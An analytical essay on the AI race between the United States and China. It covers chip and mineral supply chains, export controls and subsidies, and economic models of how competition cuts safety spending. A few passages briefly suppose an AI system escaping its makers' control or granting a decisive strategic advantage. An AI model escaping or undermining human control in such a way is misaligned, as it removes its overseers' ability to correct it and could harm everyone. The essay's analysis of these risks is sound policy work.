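# Trade, industrial policy and the AI race between states: what can restrain it, and what racing has done to safety

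## The race between states and what it would mean to restrain it

The AI race between states is a contest, chiefly between the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence and hold the chips, data centres and electricity it runs on. Many other countries spend money on AI, and a few companies build nearly all of it, but politicians who speak of "the AI race" usually mean these two governments. In the strict sense, states are racing only if each speeds up because it fears the other will get there first. Two countries that spend heavily on AI and advance quickly for other reasons are not racing in this sense.

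American talk of an AI race dates from 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), which draws on a paper by the Cambridge scholar Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, traces the phrase from there. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt led a national commission that called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) noted that the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) opens with Trump's declaration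 on 13 September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins".

People disagree about what winning the AI race would mean. Some mean being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. They often expect this to give a country a "decisive strategic advantage". According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined this term in 2014 for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. Others mean market share. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, described victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than Chinese. The goal affects trade policy, because a government that expects AGI soon will want to keep its best chips from its rival, while one that wants market share will want to sell them.

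### Armies, governments and firms

The term "AI race" covers three contests. The first is an arms race, already well under way, in which militaries adopt AI for targeting, drones and logistics because a slower army loses. The Austrian analyst Späth (2026) reports in *The Great AI Game* that a Pentagon system running on Anthropic's Claude model helped planners pick more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. The second is a technology race between states over the national base of chips, power, researchers and companies that both armies and economies draw on. The third is a commercial race in which firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers, staff and investors.

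Writers divide the AI race in different ways. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) splits its chapter on the subject into a military and a corporate race, while the historian Ferguson (2026) counts two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The divisions matter because evidence about one race does not automatically apply to another. When a laboratory rushes out a model to beat a domestic competitor, we learn something about firms but very little about whether Beijing raises its budget when Washington does.

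In practice, the contest between states overlaps with the contest between firms. By Späth's figures, private companies held 80% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, up from 40% in 2019, so a state that wants to race must rely largely on firms that were already racing for their own reasons. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, suggests that much of the confusion arises because the leading American and Chinese firms are in something close to a zero-sum fight for market share, and observers project that fight onto the firms' home countries.

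### Who depends on whom

An AI model comes at the end of a long chain of suppliers, which people in the industry call the "stack". Several links in this chain have few suppliers, and governments can use trade policy as a weapon at any of them.

American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best AI chips, and Chinese developers want them. Nvidia outsources the manufacturing. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire describes two production systems that have existed since regulation cut Chinese AI chip designers off from Taiwanese factories. In one, companies design chips in the United States and manufacture them largely in Taiwan, and in the other, they do both in China.

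The Dutch firm ASML has a near-monopoly on the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, which every advanced chip factory needs. These machines contain critical American parts, so the US government can press the Netherlands to refuse export licences for China, which was nevertheless ASML's largest market in 2025. Späth estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes 92% of the most advanced chips, with most of the rest coming from South Korea, though part of his sourcing is from 2021 and the exact share may have changed. Taiwan has reason to keep this production at home, since an irreplaceable industry makes an invasion more damaging for everyone, China included. AI processors also need stacks of very fast memory chips beside them, and nearly all of these come from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron.

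China's own leverage comes from minerals. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, including much of the ore that other countries mine, and it has restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. Späth points out that the United States has leverage over ASML only while the Netherlands depends on American parts and protection, whereas China can deny a customer access to its refineries without a third country's consent.

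Finished chips go into data centres. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, China about 15% and the European Union about 5%, so most countries that want to use AI at scale rent from American cloud companies. Developers can also get around border controls by renting, because they can use a chip without importing it. A White House official accused the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and accessing them remotely through Thailand. China's government has disputed the accusation, and Moonshot has not responded.

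Models, the last link in the chain, are the hardest to stop at a border. Many Chinese firms publish theirs as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Developers can also copy some of a closed model's ability by training a smaller model on its answers, a technique called distillation. According to Späth, open models now catch up with the best closed ones within three to six months. A model is a file, so it is much easier to move than a lithography machine, which is the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running. A government's control over trade therefore weakens steadily from the start of the chain to its end.

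### Policy tools and what counts as restraint

Trade policy is government control of what crosses the border, through tariffs, export controls, licences and market-access deals. For example, the United States lets Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China only under licence. Industrial policy is government action to build up a chosen industry at home, through subsidies, procurement, loans, land, electricity or lighter rules. An example is the American grant of up to $6.6 billion towards TSMC's factories in Arizona. The two can overlap. In late 2025 China began requiring its chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, which supports Chinese toolmakers and restricts foreign ones.

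Whether such tools could restrain the race depends on what restraint means: slower development, safer development at the same speed, or less hostile competition. A policy can achieve one of these while doing nothing for the others or setting them back.

One way to restrain the race is to slow AI development. American chip controls aim to hold back Chinese companies' work on advanced models, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes. To the extent that they succeed, they slow development in China but not in the United States, so the frontier may advance as fast as before. Withholding chips also doesn't make models safer, and relations between the two countries have suffered. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which each American measure leads China to seek leverage of its own.

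The closest example of a safety measure that doesn't slow AI development is an understanding that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. On the same trip, Trump rejected anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. The agreement doesn't delay developers because it limits how militaries use AI. It is also only a spoken promise, since VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* didn't find it in any written statement from the talks.

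Two states can become less hostile to each other without slowing their AI development. Shortly before that meeting, Bessent said in a speech that the two governments would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents while continuing to compete for supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such a channel is useful even if neither side slows down, because it makes either side less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

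The three aims can conflict. Selling China more chips would probably improve relations, but it would probably also speed up Chinese AI development. Anyone who claims that a trade deal "restrains the race" should say which outcome they mean.

### Whether "race" is the right word

The case against the word "race" is strongest for countries other than the two leaders. The Bennett School essay calls it actively harmful to "middle powers", because it makes national policy look like a choice of sides when governments would do better to find out which foreign suppliers they depend on and which they could replace. The essay treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which benefits a country that uses it well, even if it was invented elsewhere. Its example is Vietnam, whose government backs a domestic flagship firm and research on Vietnamese-language models, and relies on foreign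 partners for the rest.

Späth reaches a similar conclusion from the supply chain. He argues that no state except the US and China can secure every link for itself, however much it spends, so the others can only choose between forms of dependence. Open models already give these states enough for logistics, targeting and most government work, although a country that has built on them would be stranded if distillation stopped working. For Washington and Beijing, however, he thinks the race is real and the losses from coming second compound. But his own evidence suggests that followers catch up within months and that Chinese firms build many of the best open models, so it is not obvious why coming second would do China so much harm.

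Others doubt that even the United States and China are racing, at least to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that the AGI race is between American companies, with China as the justification. China's main national strategy for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread applications through industry and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI but commits only to exploring paths towards it. Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would need. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also find it "far from clear" that the two countries are racing. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they take the licensed H200 sales as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently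 either.

These sources are less independent than they appear. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh for their central claim about who promotes the race story, and he also co-wrote the paper behind the Transformer article. The lack of any mention of a race in public documents is also weak evidence against one, since a government racing in secret would publish much the same plans. The lack of concentrated computing power is stronger evidence, because such a concentration would be hard to hide.

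Much of what the two governments have done does suggest a race. Senior Biden officials told reporters that every move was meant to keep China from getting to powerful AI first. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. China announced a $47.5 billion chip fund in May 2024 and has reportedly restricted foreign travel by people in advanced AI work. It also has a team of former ASML engineers who reverse-engineered the company's most advanced machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, though as of June 2026 it was unclear whether the copy fully worked. China's actions show most directly that it is in a hurry to stop depending on American suppliers, which is a different goal from reaching AGI first.

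An essay in Lawfare raises a separate objection, that AI competition has no finish line and that the leader's progress often speeds up the followers because knowledge leaks so readily. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that people may really be racing and still be making a mistake, since going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

Calling AI development a race may also help to create one. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that if Chinese leaders came to believe the American claim that the loser faces permanent subjugation, they would have every reason to do whatever it took to catch up, or to stop the leader by force, perhaps over Taiwan. There is a little evidence of a milder effect. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the American Action Plan, about a race for "global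 dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

The American government's statements fit the strict definition of racing, and so do most of its actions. China fits the definition well in chips but rather poorly in AGI, at least on the public evidence. If China is hurrying mainly because the United States is denying it technology, Washington has some power to reduce that hurry. If China is building AI mainly for its own economy, an American slowdown would do little to slow it, and fear of China would be a poor reason for the United States to hurry.

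## Why competitors may spend less on safety

The claim that racing makes AI more dangerous depends on safety work slowing development, which researchers call the safety-performance trade-off. A developer that spends chips, money and months on making a system safe can't spend them on making it more capable. If this trade-off exists and the first to finish gains a great deal, each competitor has a reason to cut its safety work and to suspect that its rival is doing the same. A disaster would also hurt everyone, so a competitor that takes a risk bears only part of the potential harm. Economists call the part that falls on others an externality.

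Several groups have turned this argument into mathematical models. The models are useful for finding out what else the argument depends on and what a policy would have to change to weaken it. They can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is, because their builders have to assume how safety work affects the chance of disaster.

### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the simplest version of the argument. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, based on its talent and resources, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so choosing total safety lowers the score as much as losing one unit of capability would. The team with the highest score wins and switches on its system, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability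 1 − s.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between them. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore stays behind as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can be this safe and no safer without tempting the follower to undercut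 it, so it chooses

s = Δ/e,

or total safety if its lead is at least as large as e. The chance of disaster is 1 − s:

| Lead, in units of what total safety costs | Rival's success as bad as disaster (e = 1) | Rival's success half as bad (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% |

These percentages illustrate how strong the pressure to cut safety can be. A team with a small lead over a bitter rival accepts a 90% chance of ruin, although both teams would be better off if both took full precautions. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how much it would take to make a real AI system completely safe.

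Adding competitors usually raises the risk of disaster, because a close race becomes more likely. For teams that know each other's capabilities, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give an average disaster risk of about 42% with two teams and about 67% with five. These figures assume maximum enmity between the teams, and capabilities spread evenly between zero and twice the amount a team would give up to be completely safe.

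Reducing enmity always lowers the risk in this model, and competitors can reduce it by sharing the prize. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study a promise by every competitor to give part of its winnings to good causes. Suppose enmity is 0.8, the winner gives away half the prize, and each competitor regards money going to those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. The competitors then behave as if enmity were 0.5, and a leader with a lead of 0.4 would cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 20%. But the winner has to keep its promise after winning. Bova and colleagues admit that a company with such a windfall might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it, and hardly any court could hold a state to its promise.

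### What competitors know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that the risk can rise when teams know more about capabilities. In the example with two teams, the average risk is 42% when each team knows both capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and zero when neither knows even its own.

A team that knows only its own capability skimps on safety when it knows it is weak. But a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too, which is unlikely when there are many of them. Extra teams can therefore reduce the risk under private information when capability affects who wins much more than precautions do. When everyone's capability is public, strong teams also skimp on safety if a rival is close behind. This can make public knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge, but public knowledge can be safer when enmity between teams is low and skimping on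 safety gives a large advantage.

In this model, the competitor with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption and model the competitors as states. In their version luck also matters, and a parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how much. A state that is ahead by 0.1 after accounting for its safety work wins 52% of the time if m is 1, and 99% of the time if m is 50. Decisiveness is low early in research, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and high once a technology's remaining steps are clear.

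Emery-Xu and colleagues find that decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety is then likely to change the result. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. States that can see each other's capabilities may learn that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut safety, or that they are close and cut it drastically. In the paper's plotted example, with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than secrecy when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

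They also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for instance by running a dangerous test before it has lost. Each state then has less control over the total risk, and so less reason to be careful. Under their formula for states that don't know their own capability, if winner and loser contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 0.9, each chooses only 55% of the safety it would otherwise choose. This kind of race seems closer to AI than the original one, since a system that escapes control in the second-placed country could do as much harm as one that escapes in the first.

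Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with episodes from the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". This should have discouraged the Americans if they could have checked it, but they couldn't, so they assumed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. One case for each combination of secrecy and distance shows that the model can describe such episodes but doesn't test it. The missile case does fit the worry that officials may overestimate a rival's progress in AI and race when they have no real competitor.

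### Which game the states are in

People who think that the AI race is unstoppable often call it a prisoner's dilemma. In that game each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. The main alternative is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were sure of the other, and races only because it isn't. From the point of view of one state, the two games rank the outcomes almost identically:

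| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | Best | Second |
| Both hold back | Second | Best |
| Both race | Third | Third |
| It holds back alone | Worst | Worst |

The only disagreement is over whether a state does better by racing while its rival holds back than it does when both hold back, and a lot of policy depends on the answer. If it does, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and a state will break an agreement unless someone can punish it. If it doesn't, the race is a trust dilemma, and it is enough to show each state reliably that the other is keeping its word.

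Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs show roughly when states are in a prisoner's dilemma and when they are in a trust dilemma. Suppose that a state racing alone is certain to win but causes a disaster with probability d, so that racing alone is worth 1 − d. Suppose also that mutual restraint removes the danger and gives each state an even chance of being first, which is worth 1 − e/2, where e is the level of enmity. Racing alone is then better only if d is less than e/2. At maximum enmity, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma if they believe the risk is below 50%, and in a trust dilemma if they believe it is higher. If enmity is 0.5, the threshold is 25%. Leaders act on the risk they believe in, which may be very different from the real one. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, includes sliders so that readers can enter their own estimates.

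Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task, are in a trust dilemma. Like advocates of racing, they assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. On those assumptions, they say, a state that raced alone would fare badly. A nuclear-armed rival that saw the project coming would have reason to attack its data centres or chip factories before the system was finished. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and control would be hardest during the very sudden jump in capability that a decisive advantage requires. Even a system that stayed under control would give its operators enormous power at home, probably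 more than a democracy could survive.

This is a good reply to someone who holds both assumptions. It is less persuasive to a government that thinks control is easy, and Katzke and Futerman deliberately take no position on how likely loss of control is. They are also confident that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That looks doubtful because the same few companies build the most advanced models and serve ordinary customers with the same kinds of chips.

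Two company leaders have expressed the preferences of a trust dilemma, if we take them at their word. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Governments have said less about their preferences. Trump's rejection of controls in Shenzhen suggests that he may not be in a dilemma at all. A leader who thinks the risk is tiny and the benefits large could prefer racing over mutual restraint, which game theorists call deadlock. Such a leader would not slow down even with proof that China was holding back.

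### Races in which each side can react

The discussion so far has assumed that each competitor chooses only once, but companies and governments watch each other for years and change course. Three economics papers from 2026 examine what difference this makes, or what happens without it, and all three are about firms.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle. It rises steadily, but more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed. There is no danger while both firms are below the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, there is a chance of disaster per unit of time, which may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each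 firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

The result depends on how large the hazard is compared with the profits:

- When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, and the firms can't keep up permanent joint pacing.
- When it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so what happens depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- When it is high, pacing survives as an equilibrium and perpetual racing does not.

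Low hazards favour racing because pacing means giving up so much profit. Suppose two evenly matched firms racing together would each increase profits by 10% a year, and safety advances at half their top speed. If both kept pace with safety instead, each would give up five percentage points of profit growth a year, so pacing together would benefit them only if the hazard from racing exceeded 5% a year. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, since the firms give up less by waiting for it, but even very fast progress doesn't eliminate the racing equilibrium.

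In this model, evenly matched firms pause if they are slightly above the safety threshold but keep racing if they are far above it. Existing systems stay dangerous during a pause, so a long wait for safety to catch up may not be worth it. An agreement to slow down may therefore be easier to keep if it starts before competitors are far above the threshold.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, examines trust and observation. It assumes that a firm which stops can't start again, and that the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. A firm wants to continue as long as a further advance raises its profits, in percentage terms, faster than it adds to the hazard. Beyond that point, it prefers to stop if its rival does too. If each firm immediately sees what the other does, both stop by that point, because the first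 to stop knows that the other will notice and follow.

If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, stopping is no longer self-enforcing. A firm that stops can't count on its rival finding out in time, so racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. Mistrust has a similar effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better observation can do harm when trust is moderate, because it gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped, but stopping becomes self-enforcing again once detection is fast enough.

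This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information raises the risk, because competitors in their model choose only once. They can use information to see how close the race is, but not to cooperate. When competitors can respond to each other, information also lets one side slow down because the other has. States should therefore care most about showing each other whether they have slowed down, and less about revealing how good their latest model is. In practice the two are hard to separate, since an inspector who measures progress also learns the size of the lead.

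Other economists are less hopeful that danger will restrain firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where she works, that a firm that drops out still suffers if another causes a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss, and according to the paper even the prospect of extinction would not restrain them.

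I don't think these results flatly contradict *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. A firm that can't influence its rivals gains little by holding back, however much it fears a catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint benefits a firm because the other firm sees it and has reason to respond.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that taking resources away from competitors can backfire. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also reduce the risk, because each firm can do more safety work. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager study a related question about compute prices. In a race between two states, restricting a rival's access to chips might make it both slower and less careful.

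### An attempt to put numbers on racing

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much faster competing labs develop AI than they would under a common rule. He studies a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute between serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so in a slower takeoff, labs have more of it when they reach each level of capability.

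Three racing labs get through the takeoff in 18 months. If they had to follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69:

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
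| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The full common rule comes close to halting capability research. The takeoff still finishes because the available compute doubles every six months.

Gan attributes the difference to two forces. One is the contest for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives early. The other is the hazard externality: with three labs, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. He combines them in a "hurdle", the amount of hazard that one more month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. For N labs the hurdle is

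Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth for coming a month later), κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. Three racing labs have a hurdle of about 8.3% a month. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, the externality for another 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under a common rule only the 0.25 remains, since some lab will win the prize anyway.

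The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether we remove it before or after the externality. If we remove the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If we remove the externality first, the chance falls only to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for 39% of the improvement. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to every advantage of speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

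These numbers depend heavily on guesses. The 18 months, the 75% and the three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, and Gan describes them as scenario judgments. He also assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the prize motive would have to be if labs raced that fast for these reasons, but it can't show that they do race for the prize. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, or risks at full speed below about 12%, the model can't produce the assumed behaviour however strong the contest is. The study is an unreviewed working paper by a single economist, who used an AI model to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft.

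Some of the qualitative results are easier to believe. In Gan's model, if a rule makes every lab devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, the labs race faster in response, and the risk falls only from 75% to about 54%. For the same reason, he expects the White House Accord, which provides for safety audits but no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before. He also finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all. In his baseline case, if one lab slows down slightly, its rivals don't react. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic because in their model, one firm's credible commitment leads the others to slow down. I don't think the models can settle this, because in Gan's model, whether rivals speed up or slow down depends on the size of the prize.

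His most surprising result is that if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them. No lab could get ahead, so none would gain an advantage by moving faster. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each would consider all of the resulting danger.

Gan calls this an ideal. In practice, labs publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals can read what they do publish. The model also covers only the danger of losing control of AI, not the danger that people will use published findings to do harm. Still, it suggests that labs have less reason to race when knowledge spreads quickly. With Gan's numbers, a three-month head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 25%, and a six-month head start by about 57%. If followers catch up within three to six months, as Späth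 estimates for open models, coming first may be worth less than the racers think.

### From firms to states

Only a few of these models have states as players. Emery-Xu and colleagues and Katzke and Futerman model states, and Root's RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), treats the race as a series of moves by the United States and China. Armstrong and colleagues' "teams" could be states or companies. Gan and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model companies. Fudenberg and Koh do too, but they say in footnotes that their results might extend to competition between the United States and China.

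To apply models of a race between two labs to a race between two countries, we have to assume that each government controls how fast its country develops AI. Neither government fully does, because the companies have their own reasons to race. Each country also has several labs, which makes the race different from one between two labs. Even if both governments wanted to slow down, each would first need a rule for its own companies.

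Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms' profits grow when both advance equally. The same may be true of two economies that use AI, but two armies gain nothing against each other by improving at the same rate. If states cared only about relative strength, they would lose nothing by pausing together, so even a small shared danger would justify a pause. Each state would still be tempted to break the pause and get ahead. Purely military competition could therefore make an agreement both more valuable and harder to keep.

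A common rule needs someone to enforce it. A national regulator can fine a company or close its data centre, but states have to rely on inspection, retaliation and the value of continued cooperation. Gan examines these in a separate model of verified restraint between countries.

### When the argument fails

The argument is weaker if safety measures reduce performance little or not at all. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk shrinks as differences in capability become large compared with the performance lost to precautions. Much safety work also improves the product, since customers don't want an assistant that makes things up or deletes their files. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, but that they neglect research on rare catastrophes. It cites reports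 of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. The trade-off between safety and performance may therefore exist for the disasters that these models are about but not for everyday failures.

Buyers who insist on safety can also give companies a reason to spend more on it, provided they can tell whether they are getting it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the ability to verify what AI systems do to become one of a company's best defences against competitors. They also think the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of checking it, because checking takes human time. As the gap widens, companies find it profitable to use unverified systems, and the hidden risks fall on others. Early commercial AI did well in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can check the result in seconds. It is harder for a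 buyer to check whether a system will behave well in a situation that has never come up. Among government buyers, a defence ministry wants weapons that work but has less reason to pay for the safety of people in other countries.

A large lead gives the leader room to be careful, as the formula Δ/e shows. This is probably the best safety argument for holding China back, but it works only if the lead is secure and the measures that create it don't make the rivalry much more bitter. Suppose that export controls widen a lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety then falls from 0.4 to 0.3, so the controls have made a disaster more likely. A follower that is far behind may also become reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of states, the follower waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, as long as hostility is moderate or the follower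 isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe that work as finding that a wider gap reduces the risk when enmity is low and increases it when enmity is high.

Shared fear of disaster can also restrain competitors, but only if the fear is strong and each side believes the other feels it. Each also needs to see the other slow down soon enough to respond. American and Chinese leaders would have to agree that the danger is serious, which they have not clearly done. If only one side is afraid and it expects the other to press on, it is in the position Dziuda describes and may race too.

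## How governments pay for AI and why rivals match each other

Governments take part in the AI race mostly by helping companies, and they often justify this by pointing to the help a rival government gives its own firms. Economists had a theory of such contests long before AI. It better explains why one government starts subsidizing its firms than why a rival responds with its own subsidy.

### The aircraft example

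James Brander and Barbara Spencer argued in two papers from the 1980s that when an industry has very high fixed costs, the world market may have room for only one profitable firm, which earns far more than an ordinary business. A government that puts its own firm in this position gains at another country's expense.

*Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman, 1987) illustrates this with Boeing and Airbus, each deciding whether to build a 150-seat airliner. In the example, nobody in America or Europe will buy the plane, so each country's gain is its firm's profit minus any subsidy. In each pair below, Boeing's profit comes first. Krugman gives the figures for no subsidy and for a subsidy to Airbus alone. The last column extends his example with an equal subsidy for Boeing.

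| Who builds the aircraft | No subsidy | Europe pays Airbus 10 | Each government pays its firm 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms | −5 / −5 | −5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| Boeing alone | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 110 / 0 |
| Airbus alone | 0 / 100 | 0 / 110 | 0 / 110 |
| Neither | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| **Result** | Boeing alone | Airbus alone | Both firms |

In Krugman's example, Boeing has a head start, so without subsidies it commits first and earns 100. Airbus would lose 5 by following, so it stays out. Suppose that before Boeing commits, Europe promises Airbus 10 if it builds. Airbus will then make money whatever Boeing does. Boeing would lose 5 by going ahead, so it stays out and Airbus earns 110. European taxpayers supply 10 of that, and the other 100 is profit that would have gone to America.

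If America promises Boeing 10 as well, neither firm can deter the other from building. Both build and earn 5, but each government has paid 10, so each country is 5 worse off than if it had no aircraft industry. *Controversies in Trade Policy* (Bishop, 2009), a set of slides for a trade textbook, describes the same outcome, in which the second subsidy deters nobody and wastes public money.

America has a reason to match Europe's subsidy only if losing the industry would harm it beyond the lost profit. Once Europe has firmly committed itself, America ends up with 0 if it lets Boeing withdraw and −5 if it pays, so on profit alone it would give up. But suppose that a country without its own aircraft maker loses the equivalent of 20, because it would depend on its rival in a war. America then loses 20 by giving up and 5 by matching, so it matches, and Europe would do the same in its place. Krugman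 suggests that European governments were in a prisoner's dilemma over telephone equipment. Each protected its own suppliers, so no supplier could cut costs by producing for the whole of Europe.

A government may pay for an AI industry that loses money if it expects AI to decide wars or fears that a rival could cut off its chips. Governments that fear each other can therefore keep competing on subsidies even after they stop expecting a profit.

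The example also requires governments to know a lot about the companies. In one of Bishop's variations, Boeing has better technology than Europe realises and can earn 5 even when both firms build. A European subsidy of 25 then brings Airbus into the market without driving Boeing out, so Europe spends 25 to give Airbus a profit of 5. Krugman cites work showing that if the firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, the best policy may be an export tax rather than a subsidy.

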